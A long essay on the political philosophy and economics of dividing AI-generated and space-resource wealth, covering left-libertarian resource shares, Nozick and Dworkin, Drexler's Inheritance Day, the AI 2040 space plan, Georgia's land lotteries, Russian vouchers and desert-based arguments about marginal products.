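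Owners of natural resources would therefore pay that value into a worldwide fund, which would pay everyone the same amount, as a regular income or an initial grant of capital. For land, Steiner sets the payment at the rent of the site without anything people have built on it. If a data centre would rent for 100 units a year and the empty land for 5, its owner owes 5. Steiner regards the grant as redress from people who hold more than their share, which makes it easier for a libertarian to accept than a general duty to help the poor.

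*Natural Resources: the Demands of Equality* describes the usual claim as one to equal benefits from resources, rather than to equal amounts of oil or land. Left-libertarians disagree about how to measure those benefits. Michael Otsuka lets people take unowned resources if they leave others enough for an equally good opportunity for welfare, so a disabled person may be due a larger share than an able-bodied one. Steiner divides the value of resources equally, but he also counts genes as natural resources and would tax parents on the value of their children's genes. Families whose children had poor genetic luck would gain from this.

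### Sunlight, space and radio spectrum

Advanced AI could make enormous unowned resources usable. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) expect superintelligence to open up resources far beyond Earth, which self-replicating spacecraft could colonise. Nobody made the Sun or the asteroids, and dividing them equally would take income from hardly anyone. Nobody made radio frequencies either, but broadcasters and telephone companies already hold licences to many of them, so the settlers' situation applies only to the unused frequencies.

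*Splitting the Sun Equally* sketches how equal ownership of sunlight might work. Each person would own a slice equal to one nine-billionth of the Sun's output. Anyone whose solar panels collected less than their slice would pay nothing, and anyone who collected more would have to rent the excess from others. Everyone would post a price for their slice, and the state would match each renter with the cheapest slice still available and send a bill. Cheating would be difficult because solar panels are hard to hide. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so one slice is about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly two thousand times the power humanity now uses.

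Charging rent too early would be a mistake, according to the sketch. If a company managed to collect 1 per cent of the Sun's unused light today, whatever it sold would become very cheap, and no one would miss the light. Charging rent makes sense once there are so many spacecraft around the Sun that each one collects light another could have used.

This answers part of an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* attributes to the economist Israel Kirzner, who held that whoever discovers a resource in effect creates it and so deserves to own it. Sunlight near the Sun is worthless to people who cannot reach it, so an AI company that found a way to collect it could claim to have created its value. But the rent of a resource is what someone else would pay to use it, so the company would owe almost nothing while nobody else could reach the light. As others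 learned to reach it, the rent would rise, and the company could no longer claim that the light was useless to everyone else. A discoverer may deserve a reward for arriving early, but hardly permanent ownership.

### Models and chips

The argument is much weaker for AI systems themselves, which engineers, factory workers, investors and writers all helped to produce. Some people at the starting date can claim to have made what is being divided, which none of Ackerman's settlers could. Under Steiner's own theory, the makers would keep most of the value. Suppose, for illustration, that natural resources account for 5 per cent of the windfall. Only 50 of the 1,000 units would then go into the common fund. Each person would receive 12.5 units from it, and the owner would end up with 962.5 before settling any debt to the writer.

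An egalitarian can try to count more of the wealth as natural. Steiner conceded in 1994 that everything in such schemes depends on what counts as "natural". The legal scholar Barbara Fried has collected candidates, including whatever the previous generation left behind, traditional public goods such as laws and police, a community's productive capacity and well-functioning markets. If all of these count, and inherited knowledge with them, very little AI wealth remains for its makers. But the theory then looks much like ordinary egalitarianism. Fried makes a similar objection, and Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka reply in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* that their view is a distinct alternative.

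Automation itself might also weaken the makers' claim. If AI systems design and build their own successors for twenty generations, human effort contributes very little to the latest machine. Someone who thinks that effort creates ownership could compare its output to manna, which no living person worked to produce. Steiner could not make this comparison, because he holds that whoever owns a thing also owns what they make with it, however many steps there are. Ordinary opinion seems divided. People let a farmer keep the fruit of an old tree, but many would object if one farmer's tree fed the world and the farmer charged everyone to eat.

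Another argument is that some people will own AI shares mainly through luck, because they were born in the right country or worked for the right company. Dworkin distinguishes brute luck, which people could not have chosen, from option luck, which results from a deliberate gamble, and holds people responsible only for option luck. An investor who risked savings on an AI company can claim option luck. The heir, who had no savings to risk, never had the same gamble available. This supports taxing some of the gains, but it does not show that everyone has an equal claim to them.

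The supply of manna or sunlight also does not depend on how it will be divided, whereas people build AI partly because they expect to profit. If they know in advance that everyone will receive an equal share, some may build less or nothing, which would shrink the pool. Equal division of produced wealth therefore needs a further argument, such as that the makers deserve less than they think or that a very unequal society would be intolerable.

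### Free exchange after an equal start

Nozick's story of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain defends fortunes that result from voluntary payments, but it is also an argument against equality. Even if everyone starts with an equal share, the shares become unequal once spectators pay Chamberlain an extra $250,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* identifies two difficulties for anyone who calls this result unjust. The equal shares and the payments were both just, so it is hard to see where the injustice came from. And if the spectators were entitled to their money, they were presumably entitled to give it to Chamberlain. Steiner remarked that theories which keep restoring a pattern of distribution "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

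An equal start without later correction escapes this objection. If the writer, the clerk and the heir each pay the owner 50 units to use the AI after the division, the owner has 400 and the others have 200 each. A rule that requires equality only on the starting date permits this. Nozick would still object to the initial division, because he denies that there is a common pool to share out. In his view, most things come into existence already belonging to the people who made them or traded for them. That is a serious objection to dividing up models and chips, but it does not apply to unclaimed sunlight.

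Egalitarians who want equality to last longer can also reply to Nozick. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s “Wilt Chamberlain” Argument for Libertarianism* (2024) suggests taxing Chamberlain a little more each year and spending the money on the least wealthy, so that people are equal over their lifetimes without anyone reversing a ticket sale. John Rawls held that Chamberlain was only entitled to his income after taxes that everyone knew about in advance. If he pays 70 per cent of the $250,000, the state collects $175,000, or 17.5 cents per spectator, and breaks no promise to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Nozick's behalf that needs and opportunities change unpredictably, so the government would have to keep changing its rules and upsetting people's plans. That is a drawback, but people already plan their lives under changing tax laws, and few feel that each change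 takes away something they own.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected the assumption that the spectators' money was exclusively theirs. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he replied that if people own everything jointly, everyone keeps some say over what the others do with their property. In an example from the same notes, everyone in Chamberlain's town works in a mine, and he becomes rich enough to buy it. The townspeople would then depend on him for their jobs, although each had agreed only to pay for a basketball game. An AI company could gain similar power through a great many small purchases by its customers, and an equal start would not prevent it.

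### Why the equal start should happen only once

Dworkin himself attacked the combination of equal starting shares and free markets afterwards. He called it a "starting-gate theory" and thought it "hardly a coherent political theory at all". He argued that if justice requires an auction when the survivors land, it should also require one from time to time afterwards. He also argued that a free market, if just later, should have been just at the landing, even if the fastest runner took the best beach. Nothing about the landing seems to explain why equality matters only then.

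Dworkin's complaint is partly about what happens after the auction. Some survivors have talents that others will pay for, some are lucky, and some fall ill. A person who has lost everything would hear only that they once had an equal share. Dworkin wanted people's resources to reflect the choices they make over a lifetime, but not the abilities they happen to have, so he applied the envy test to whole lives. Under this test, nobody may complain that a hard worker is richer this year if they could have had the same work and income. He dealt with unequal talents by adding taxes modelled on an imaginary insurance market rather than by repeating the auction.

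For natural resources, left-libertarians have a good answer to the charge that the starting date is arbitrary. The landing matters because that is when unowned things become property. A second equal division would have to take them from people who may have paid for them, improved them or gone without something else to keep them. On this view, the starting date for each resource is the day someone can first claim it. Asteroids would each have their own date, and the date for land on Earth passed long ago. But this answer does not help with AI models, which already have owners on any date a government might choose. The starting date would then be a political decision, and it would be hard to answer Dworkin's question of why it should be that day rather than another.

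An economy run by AI would also weaken Dworkin's complaint about talent. If machines outperform everyone at nearly everything, a gifted surgeon and a mediocre one both live on what they own, and differences in ability matter less than they did on the island. Differences in saving could matter more. If two people start with 250 units each, and one reinvests every return while the other spends half, a wide gap will open. Dworkin might accept that gap as the result of their choices. He would find it harder to accept if the second person had to spend the money on medicine, or if the gap carried over to their children. And someone who lost all 250 units in a bad investment could no longer recover by finding a job, as an unlucky survivor on the island usually could.

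### Debts and valid claims

Ackerman's settlers owe one another nothing when they arrive, but people alive on a real starting date will have loans, pensions, unpaid bills and grievances. In the example, equal division gives the owner and the unpaid writer the same share and cancels the heir's claim to the stolen asset. Suppose the heir had also lent the clerk 100 units the week before. If the new start cancels the loan, the clerk gains 100 at the heir's expense for no good reason, and people will stop lending as the date approaches. Enforcing the loan avoids these problems, but then what people end up with depends partly on what happened before the starting date.

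One reply is that old claims are often impossible to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Nozick considers whether people should set aside long-past injustices when they lack the information to rectify them properly. Most property has theft, fraud or conquest somewhere in its history, and an equal division may be fairer than a guess about who owes what to whom. But this argument applies only to claims that nobody can trace. As the article also says, someone who grabbed a neighbour's goat yesterday should return it, regardless of how we treat injustices from the distant past.

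A more modest rule would limit the clean slate to the windfall and leave ordinary contracts and lawsuits alone. The heir could still sue after the equal division. If a court ordered the return of 50 units, taking them out of the windfall before dividing it would reduce everyone's equal share to 237.5. The writer and the clerk would each lose 12.5 for a robbery they had nothing to do with, and the heir would pay a quarter of the heir's own compensation. If the owner, whose business the stolen asset helped to fund, instead paid the whole amount after the division, the owner would have 200, the heir 300, and the writer and the clerk 250 each.

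## How an equal first division would be carried out

Governments that agreed on equal shares would still have to decide which assets to divide, when, and among whom. They would also have to decide whether people may sell their shares and who protects those shares. Two proposals for dividing outer space, written forty years apart, answer most of these questions.

### Inheritance Day

The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler made the older proposal in the notes to his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). The programmer Hal Finney later quoted it at length on a mailing list (Finney 2001, *Re: Land rights*). Drexler expected self-replicating machines to open up the resources of space, and he compared three ways of assigning those resources.

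The first option is first come, first served. Someone with a suitable replicator could release it and claim every unclaimed object in the universe as fast as the machines could reach them. Drexler thought this had little moral justification. The second is to divide everything equally and keep redividing it, which rewards whichever group grows fastest. If 99 per cent of people kept their numbers constant while the other 1 per cent doubled theirs every 25 years, the small group would be entitled to half of all resources after about 165 years and to 99 per cent after about 330. If that group kept growing, everyone would eventually be poor.

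Drexler therefore preferred to divide space equally only once. Everyone alive on "Inheritance Day" would receive a permanent share, which they could sell or give away. They would provide for their descendants out of that share. He thought socialists could accept this because it makes everyone equally rich, and libertarians because it takes nobody's property. He left lawyers to work out what "equal" means in practice.

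He suggested 12 April 2011, fifty years after Yuri Gagarin's flight and thirty after the first flight of the space shuttle, but no division took place that day. The anniversary mattered because people who need to coordinate tend to settle on an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. A double anniversary stands out among dates in the way that equal shares stand out among possible divisions.

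### The space plan in AI 2040

The newer proposal comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. In its main text, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement, the Space Governance Plan, cover what happens afterwards. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because it worried about how Washington policymakers would react to auctions for galaxies.

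According to critics' description of the supplement, people everywhere would receive claims to space, which they could trade for assets on Earth. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing resources in stages, with 10 per cent assigned now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. Another idea is to reserve a tenth for people who acted altruistically.

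In the epilogue, some people buy other people's galaxies, so wealth from before AGI turns into permanent ownership of much of the universe. The people who sold become a permanent underclass, though a very rich one by the standards of 2026. The AI Futures Project generally recommends the policies in its scenario and predicts their effects, but it lists the space plan under "speculative analysis". Replying to readers of the Alignment Forum announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors says the epilogue was an attempt to describe concretely what a solution might look like, and that in practice people should mostly leave such problems to AIs that are good enough at philosophy.

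### Which assets, and when

Drexler wrote that a treaty had already declared space "the common heritage of all mankind". As Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains, the Moon Agreement uses this principle and calls for an international regime to share out the Moon's resources among all countries, whatever their level of development. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the agreement. Its shares would go to countries rather than individuals, so if every country received the same amount, each of Iceland's 400,000 people would get about 3,500 times as much as each of India's 1.4 billion.

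The assets differ in quality too. A nearby asteroid might produce income within decades, but a distant galaxy would produce none for millions of years. Giving everyone the same small percentage of everything avoids having to value each object, but nobody can do much with one nine-billionth of the Sun. A reader of *Splitting the Sun Equally* suggests letting people commit their portion to a project they like, such as making Mars habitable, instead of renting it to the highest bidder.

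Governments that divided space in the 2030s might know as little about what they were dividing as Spain and Portugal did when they divided the Americas. Those two countries finished negotiating their treaty within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. *Carving up the future* points out that they had no maps and had not even agreed that he had found a new continent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

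Waiting is also risky, because somebody may take the resources in the meantime. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make its advantage permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. The United States may already be gaining such a lead. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) discusses why it could have around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in service. A government in that position would have little reason to accept an equal share later. Countries could reduce this risk by agreeing early that seizing resources before the division gives no one a claim to them, and leaving the division itself until they know more. They would have to make this agreement before any country was strong enough to ignore it.

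### Who counts, and how to stop people adding claimants

Households in Maresca's model accumulate wealth in advance. People would gain nothing by doing this under equal division, but because each person would receive a payment, they might gain by having more children or, if technology allowed it, by copying themselves.

Ordinary births are a minor problem if Inheritance Day is near, since a pregnancy takes nine months and the child, not the parent, would own the extra share. Drexler worried about faster methods of reproduction, so he proposed that if anyone found and used a way to raise human reproduction rates tenfold or more before Inheritance Day, the date would immediately move back to 12 April of the previous year.

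Copies of minds are harder to deal with. *Splitting the Sun Equally* imagines a person who exists as a computer simulation, buys a great deal of computing power, runs a million copies of themself, exploits the copies' slices of sunlight and then archives all but one. Far fewer copies could distort a small division. If the owner in the four-person example made 96 copies before the 1,000 units were divided equally, there would be 100 claimants with 10 units each. The owner and the copies would have 970 units, leaving 30 for the writer, the clerk and the heir to share.

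A government could count a person and all their copies as one claimant. The group would then get 250 units however large it was, so copying would bring no advantage. But the copies might live apart for centuries and become as different as cousins, each with about 2.6 units and no say in having been created. Drexler's rule leaves children in a similar position, because those born after the date have only what their parents give them. The child of someone who gambled away a galaxy would start with nothing. Ackerman objected to this kind of outcome, arguing that each generation is owed an equal start. Requiring anyone who creates a new person to give them a minimum share from the creator's own holdings would protect the newcomer without taking from anyone else, but it would also prevent people with too little wealth from having children.

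### The Coase theorem and Georgia's land lotteries

Finney writes that who receives what at first matters less if people can trade, because the land will end up in efficient use anyway. In that case, he says, "you might as well have the Pope divide everything up". He is applying the Coase theorem, which holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will trade until each resource is in its most valuable use, regardless of who owned it first.

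Suppose that a patch of sunlight is worth 100 units to the clerk and 300 to the owner, who would use it to power a data centre. If the clerk gets it, the owner can buy it for between 100 and 300 units. If the owner gets it, the owner keeps it. The data centre runs in both cases, but the clerk is at least 100 units richer in the first. The theorem therefore gives no reason to be indifferent about fairness, and it helps egalitarians by suggesting that assets can be divided equally without being wasted.

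*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that markets would continue to allocate goods efficiently after transformative AI and the colonisation of space. The argument is weakest in its assumption that bargaining takes no time or money. AI agents might well reduce both, but they could not send an offer to another galaxy faster than light.

Georgia unintentionally tested the theorem between 1805 and 1833, when it gave away most of its territory by lottery. Surveyors had first cut the land into lots of a fixed size that varied by district. Many lots had 202.5 acres, but some had 490, others 160, and those in the gold-mining districts 40. Winners did not have to live on their land or farm it, and they could sell it immediately. If the theorem described this market well, farmers would soon have merged or split the lots into farms of whatever size worked best, regardless of where the surveyors had drawn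 the lines.

In *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem in the Short and Long Run* (2014), the economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie compared later farm sizes in parts of Georgia where the original lots differed in size. The size of the original lots still strongly predicted farm size more than half a century later. The market eventually undid the first allocation, as the Coase theorem predicts, but this took about 150 years, or five or six generations of farmers. Merging two farms requires a neighbour who is willing to sell, and moving a boundary is expensive once people have built houses, fences and roads around it.

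Bleakley and Ferrie also studied how winning affected families in the 1832 lottery of Cherokee land, in which about 85,000 people competed for some 18,000 lots of 160 acres. Nearly every eligible man took part and winners were drawn at random, so later differences between winners and losers can be attributed to the prize. A lot was worth about as much as the median man's entire wealth. *Up from Poverty?* (2013) traces the entrants to the 1850 census, when winners were richer on average, but the poorest third of winners were about as poor as the poorest third of losers.

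The advantage did not reach the next generation. In *Shocking Behavior* (2016), Bleakley and Ferrie report that winners had slightly more children than losers but were no more likely to send them to school. As adults, winners' sons were no wealthier, better paid or more literate than losers' sons, and winners' grandchildren did no better in schooling or literacy.

These results suggest that a single equal grant might do less for poor families than its advocates hope. But they are weak evidence of how long inequality would last in an automated economy, because a Georgian whose father had lost the lottery, or had won and wasted the prize, could still earn a living by working.

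Georgia had no just claim to the land it gave away, which it had taken from the Creek and Cherokee nations. It held the 1832 lottery while Cherokee families were still living on the lots. In 1838 American soldiers drove them out, and thousands died on the march west known as the Trail of Tears. The state admitted mainly white men to the draw, along with some widows and orphans, and excluded enslaved people. The draw was fair to those who entered. A division of AI wealth could likewise treat everyone on its list equally and still be unjust, if the pool contained stolen property or the list left people out.

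### Russia's vouchers

Russia's voucher privatisation, a closer parallel to dividing up existing AI companies, made selling quick and easy. From October 1992 the government offered every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles. About 144 million people took one. They could exchange it for shares in state enterprises, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Prices rose about 25-fold that year, and many people needed the cash. Even at $20 each, a high price for a voucher, all the vouchers together were worth less than $3 billion.

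The vouchers did not spread ownership evenly, partly because the rules favoured insiders. Roughly three quarters of enterprises chose an option that let their managers and workers buy 51 per cent of the voting shares before outsiders could bid. Blasi, Kroumova and Kruse, in *Kremlin Capitalism* (1997), found that insiders held 58 per cent of the average privatised company in 1996, including 18 per cent held by managers, while outside investors held 32 per cent and the state 9 per cent. Ownership was far more concentrated by the early 2000s, when 22 business groups accounted for about 40 per cent of sales and employment in the industries that Guriev and Rachinsky surveyed for *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005).

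Critics of tradable claims to space cite Russia's voucher privatization as a warning, though vouchers account for only some of the fortunes made in that period. Some of the largest came from the "loans for shares" deals of 1995 and 1996, in which the government let a few banks acquire stakes in oil and metal companies cheaply. Still, many Russians sold assets they could not value to buyers who knew more, when they badly needed money. People with claims to galaxies could easily end up in the same position.

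### Whether people may sell

A reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that the concentration in the epilogue could happen, because there would not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of claimants. But a shortage of money would push the price down. The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion. If buyers spent 1 per cent of that buying every claim to the reachable universe, each of 8 billion people would receive $625. The reachable universe contains perhaps 20 billion galaxies' worth of matter, so each person would be selling two and a half galaxies. Many people would refuse, some for religious reasons or out of curiosity about what might become of their galaxies, but someone who lives on two dollars a day might accept.

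The critics of *AI 2040* think that people who sold would lose something far more important than luxury goods. If energy can ultimately be used to extend life, the owner of a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as the owner of one. They add that inequality can no longer be defended in the usual way, as a reward for work and a means of keeping markets functioning, once people no longer work. And people who expect their wealth on the eve of AGI to buy galaxies have a reason to take reckless gambles now and to oppose safety measures that would delay the payout. The argument about lifespans assumes that life can be extended in proportion to energy, and that the billionth century is worth as much as the first. The argument about incentives needs neither assumption, and it is a more serious objection to a plan whose main purpose is to make the arrival of superintelligence safer.

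One remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody can sell them or give them away. American law already prevents people from signing away their Social Security benefits and most pensions, and nobody may sell themselves into slavery. Making shares inalienable blocks trades that both sides want, but letting people rent out their shares, as in the scheme for slices of sunlight, removes much of this problem.

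But a long lease is nearly a sale. If the tenant pays all the rent in advance, a lease of n years transfers a fraction 1 − (1 + r)^−n of the asset's value, where r is the interest rate. At 5 per cent, a one-year lease transfers about 5 per cent, a ten-year lease 39 per cent and a hundred-year lease more than 99 per cent. An effective ban would therefore have to limit leases to a few years, and also stop people from borrowing against their shares. Short leases suit sunlight in the solar system but are impractical for a galaxy that takes millions of years to reach. Employers might also get round a ban. *Splitting the Sun Equally* notes that a solar power company could require its staff to rent it their sunlight at a discount.

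The waiting period is milder. It keeps people from selling in a panic or before anyone knows what the claims are worth, but only if courts refuse to enforce promises to sell later. After it ends, better-informed buyers may still have an advantage over sellers.

Releasing resources in stages limits the damage from one bad decision. If the first round released 10 per cent of the resources and everybody sold their entire allotment, the other 90 per cent would remain for later rounds, provided that people could not sell future allotments in advance. A critic of *AI 2040* proposes setting the stages by distance, assigning everything within 1,000 light-years first and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later. If stars were evenly spread, the first stage would cover a thousandth of what lies within 10,000 light-years, so early mistakes would matter little. Governments could also use each round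 to correct faults in the one before.

Dividing each later round equally among the people then alive would reward whoever had multiplied most, which is the problem Drexler wanted to avoid. The critic would instead allocate later rounds through a competition or some civic process, with adjustments for people who had used their earlier holdings to improve their own abilities. Governments could also fix the list of claimants at the start and let later generations inherit places on it. People would then gain nothing by multiplying, but a child's share would depend on how many siblings it had.

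### Who enforces the shares

Finney's main objection to Inheritance Day is that its property rights would be hard to enforce. Homesteaders are there to notice and deal with intruders, while distant owners may never learn that someone has taken their property. He agrees with Drexler that rewarding settlers could set off a terrible race between replicators, but he thinks the race might happen anyway, with asteroids turned into well-defended fortresses and the deeds on Earth reduced to "so much worthless paper". *3 stages of competition for the long term future* raises a similar worry, arguing that Earth's entire economy could not compete with whoever owned a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors around the Sun. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence at all, and so mocks the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day be exchangeable for moons and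 galaxies.

In Georgia, distant owners could rely on their titles because the state had soldiers and courts nearby. Nobody could police other galaxies from Earth. As Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out, even the inhabitants of neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a conquest, and those in each galaxy would prefer to leave the response to others. The essay develops a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement that every probe leaving to settle another star must carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops the colony from seizing others' resources. It would remain stronger than anyone in the colony and would block any departing probe that lacked a copy of it. It could also enforce contracts between distant owners, which would help a landlord on Earth collect rent.

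This would answer Finney's objection, because the distant owner would now have a nightwatchman at the star. It would also give one set of programs power over every settled star. Forethought acknowledges that identical nightwatchmen could all have the same fault, that varying their designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty, and that bad rules might become permanent. Each nightwatchman would probably have to monitor every large industrial site in its system. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. It suggests that they might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another.

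## Whether producers deserve what they contribute

Equal division ignores who made the things it divides. Many people would object that the owner in the example built something and the heir did not, so the owner deserves more. This is a claim about desert, which differs from a claim about property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes desert as a relation between a person, what the person deserves (such as praise or money), and the desert base, which is the fact about the person that makes them deserving.

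The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes desert from entitlement. The holder of a winning lottery ticket is entitled to the jackpot but did nothing to deserve it. A runner who led the race until tripping at the last hurdle may deserve a medal without being entitled to one. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan, who defends a meritocratic theory of justice, adds two conditions for desert, according to a review of his book *Justice and the Meritocratic State* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The basis for desert must be something about the person, so a student who copies an essay does not deserve the grade. The reward must also be proportional to the achievement.

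Proportion can be absolute or comparative. In *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, Behrle gives an example in which A deserves 4 and B deserves 2. If B receives 4, A still deserves 4 in absolute terms, but 8 in comparison with B.

### Contribution, effort and sacrifice

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) lists three common desert bases for people who produce something together: how much each contributed, how much effort each made, and how much each sacrificed. These can lead to very different shares. Suppose two programmers earn 120 units together. The first worked 10 hours, hated all of them and added 90 units of value. The second worked 30 hours, enjoyed them and added 30 units. Dividing by contribution gives the first programmer 90 units and the second 30. Dividing by effort, measured in hours, reverses those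 shares. Dividing by sacrifice might give all 120 units to the first programmer, who hated the work.

People control their effort better than its results, but paying for effort favours slow workers, and nobody can see how hard someone else is trying. Desert could instead be based on sacrifice. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that people deserve income only as compensation for burdens such as dirty or dangerous work. Extra pay would then only offset extra hardship, leaving everyone about equally well off.

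Defenders of high incomes therefore usually appeal to contribution rather than effort, because one programmer may well contribute a thousand times as much as another but can hardly work a thousand times as hard.

### The argument from marginal products

Economists measure a worker's contribution by the marginal product, which is how much output would fall if the worker left and the employer rearranged everything else as well as possible. If a company earns 1,000 with ten engineers and 920 with nine, an engineer's marginal product is 80. If the company pays only 60, a rival can offer an engineer 70 and still profit. If engineers cost 90, the company does better with nine. Competition therefore pushes engineers' pay towards 80.

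Clark, in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), turned this into a defence of the market. He claimed that the distribution of income follows a natural law which, without friction, would give every agent of production the wealth that agent creates. If employers regularly kept part of what workers produced, he wrote, every right-minded person should become a socialist. The historians Fiorito and Vatiero say that Clark attached an ethical property to payment by marginal product. But Clark also wrote that whether people ought to receive what they produce was a matter of pure ethics, outside his inquiry.

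The economist Gregory Mankiw supplied the missing ethical premise in 2010. Mankiw, in *Spreading the Wealth Around*, calls his view the Just Deserts Theory. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve an income that reflects what they contribute to society.
2. A person's contribution is the market value of what their labour and property add to output.
3. In a competitive market, people earn exactly that value.
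4. So in a competitive market people get what they deserve.

Mankiw supports the claim about desert with common reactions to wealth. Few people resent the fortunes of Steven Spielberg or J. K. Rowling, but many resent a chief executive who fills the board with cronies, or a banker who collects a bonus after a government bailout. He also tries to discredit the main rival view among economists, utilitarianism, which tells governments to maximise total well-being. Tall people earn more on average, and they can't change their height to avoid a tax. Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl calculated that a utilitarian government should therefore charge a tall American man who earns $50,000 about $4,500 more in tax than a short man with the same income. Most people recoil from this or laugh. Their reaction counts against utilitarianism, but it gives little support to the claim that people deserve what they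 contribute, since an egalitarian can also think that height should not affect tax.

Mankiw also argues from a hypothetical case in which any group may leave society and trade only among its members. Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that, as the number of people grows, the only divisions that no group would want to leave are those that competitive markets produce. Mankiw concludes that under any other division some group would leave because it was not getting its just deserts. But the ability to leave is a measure of bargaining power. If robots did all the work, their owners could leave with the robots and lose nothing, while people without robots would have almost nothing to live on. By this test the owners would deserve nearly everything, even if they had inherited the robots.

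The theory allows more taxation than one might expect. Someone who harms bystanders receives more than they contributed, so a government may tax pollution, and presumably an AI company that exposes others to serious risks. The government may also charge people for public goods such as courts and police in proportion to how much they benefit. Mankiw even counts poverty relief as a public good, because people who care about the poor would each prefer someone else to pay.

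Critics deny that real markets pay people what they contribute. In a reply to Mankiw's *Defending the One Percent* (2013), the economist Robert Solow wrote that the median chief executive of a large broker-dealer firm was paid about as much as other chief executives until 1995, but 7 to 10 times as much in the following decade (reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*). He doubted that these executives' usefulness to society had risen to match. *Just Deserts* objects that stories of bad behaviour draw attention away from differences in bargaining power, which affect pay even when nobody cheats.

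Mankiw could accept that some incomes are too high and still defend the principle. Mulligan takes a similar approach. He considers economic rents, roughly the income people extract without adding anything, undeserved and would tax them. For an AI company, this would mean separating the profit it makes from having a better product from the profit it makes from being the only seller. Clark's theory is of limited help here because it describes a static economy, in which technology, tastes and the quantities of labour and capital have all stopped changing, nearly the opposite of an economy in an AI boom.

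### Luck, scarcity and demand

Even in a perfectly competitive market, part of what people earn comes from abilities they were born with. Solow argued that nobody deserves the part of their income that comes from their parents' wealth, connections or DNA. He admitted that separating effort from luck numerically may be impractical.

Mulligan replies that people do not have their own genes by luck. A person with different parents and different genes would have been someone else, so nobody could have been born with worse genes. This may be right about luck, but the main worry is about responsibility, and people are no more responsible for a talent they were bound to have than for one they got by chance.

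A better reply is that desert does not always require responsibility. Kuppler and colleagues mention a customer who deserves compensation for a faulty product without being responsible for the fault. The objection also threatens to prove too much. The ability to concentrate or persevere may be as much a gift as mathematical talent, so if people can deserve things only on the basis of what they already deserve, they cannot deserve anything for effort either. Mulligan does insist on equal opportunity. He would allow differences in pay that reflect talent, but not those that arise because one child had rich parents. (Experiments on how much people hold luck against others are a separate matter, since they show what people believe rather than who is right.)

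The market value of work also depends on how many others can do it and how much customers want it. Suppose a translator earns 100 units a day, and then AI translation becomes nearly free and the same work earns 5. If people deserve the market value of what they add, the translator now deserves 95 per cent less for working as hard and as well as before.

A defender can answer that contribution means benefit to others, and that a translation does little to benefit someone who can get one free. This is reasonable, but prices measure benefit imperfectly. Rich customers can pay more than poor ones for something they need less, so a therapist for billionaires will seem to contribute more than a therapist for cleaners. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about countries in a 1982 review, extracted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014). He remarked that an Indian barber may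 produce no less than a British one but certainly earns much less.

### Whether a joint product has separate makers

Sen's more fundamental objection is that a marginal product does not show who produced what. He called personal production a fiction, "more convenient for some than for others". When inputs depend on one another, nobody can work out how much of the total each one produced, though a manager can still use marginal products to decide whether to hire another worker or buy another machine.

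In the four-person example, the owner makes 200 instead of 1,000 without the writer's texts, so the writer's marginal product is 800. Without the owner there is no AI, so the owner's marginal product is 1,000. If people deserve their marginal products, the two together deserve 1,800 units, but only 1,000 exist. Marginal products add up to total output only under special conditions, for instance when doubling every input doubles output and all inputs earn their marginal products. Formulas such as the Shapley value can make the shares add up in other cases, but one still has to explain why people deserve what the formula gives them.

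Sen was replying to the development economist Peter Bauer, who answered him in The New York Review of Books. Bauer said he had claimed that people normally earn their incomes rather than extract them from others, not that everyone gets their just deserts. He did not see why it should be unjust for those who produce more to have more. Sen replied that this assumed one can identify what each person produced, which was the point in question.

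Behrle thinks Sen's objection is not decisive. If a factory makes one fewer chair when a carpenter stays home, there may be no specific chair that the carpenter built, but one chair could still measure how important the carpenter was as a cause of the total. Behrle therefore grants that individual contributions can be measured, but argues that they mostly reflect factors other than the individual.

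In Behrle's main example, a hundred people build a house of mud and thatch that magically multiplies whatever they put inside by a hundred. Each builder brings a little material, and the house would have stood without any one of them. Ninety-nine of them then put in one bushel of wheat each, and the last puts in ten. The house turns these 109 bushels into 10,900. The last person's marginal product is 1,000 bushels, and each of the others' is 100. But their work on the house does not appear in anyone's marginal product, because no single builder was necessary.

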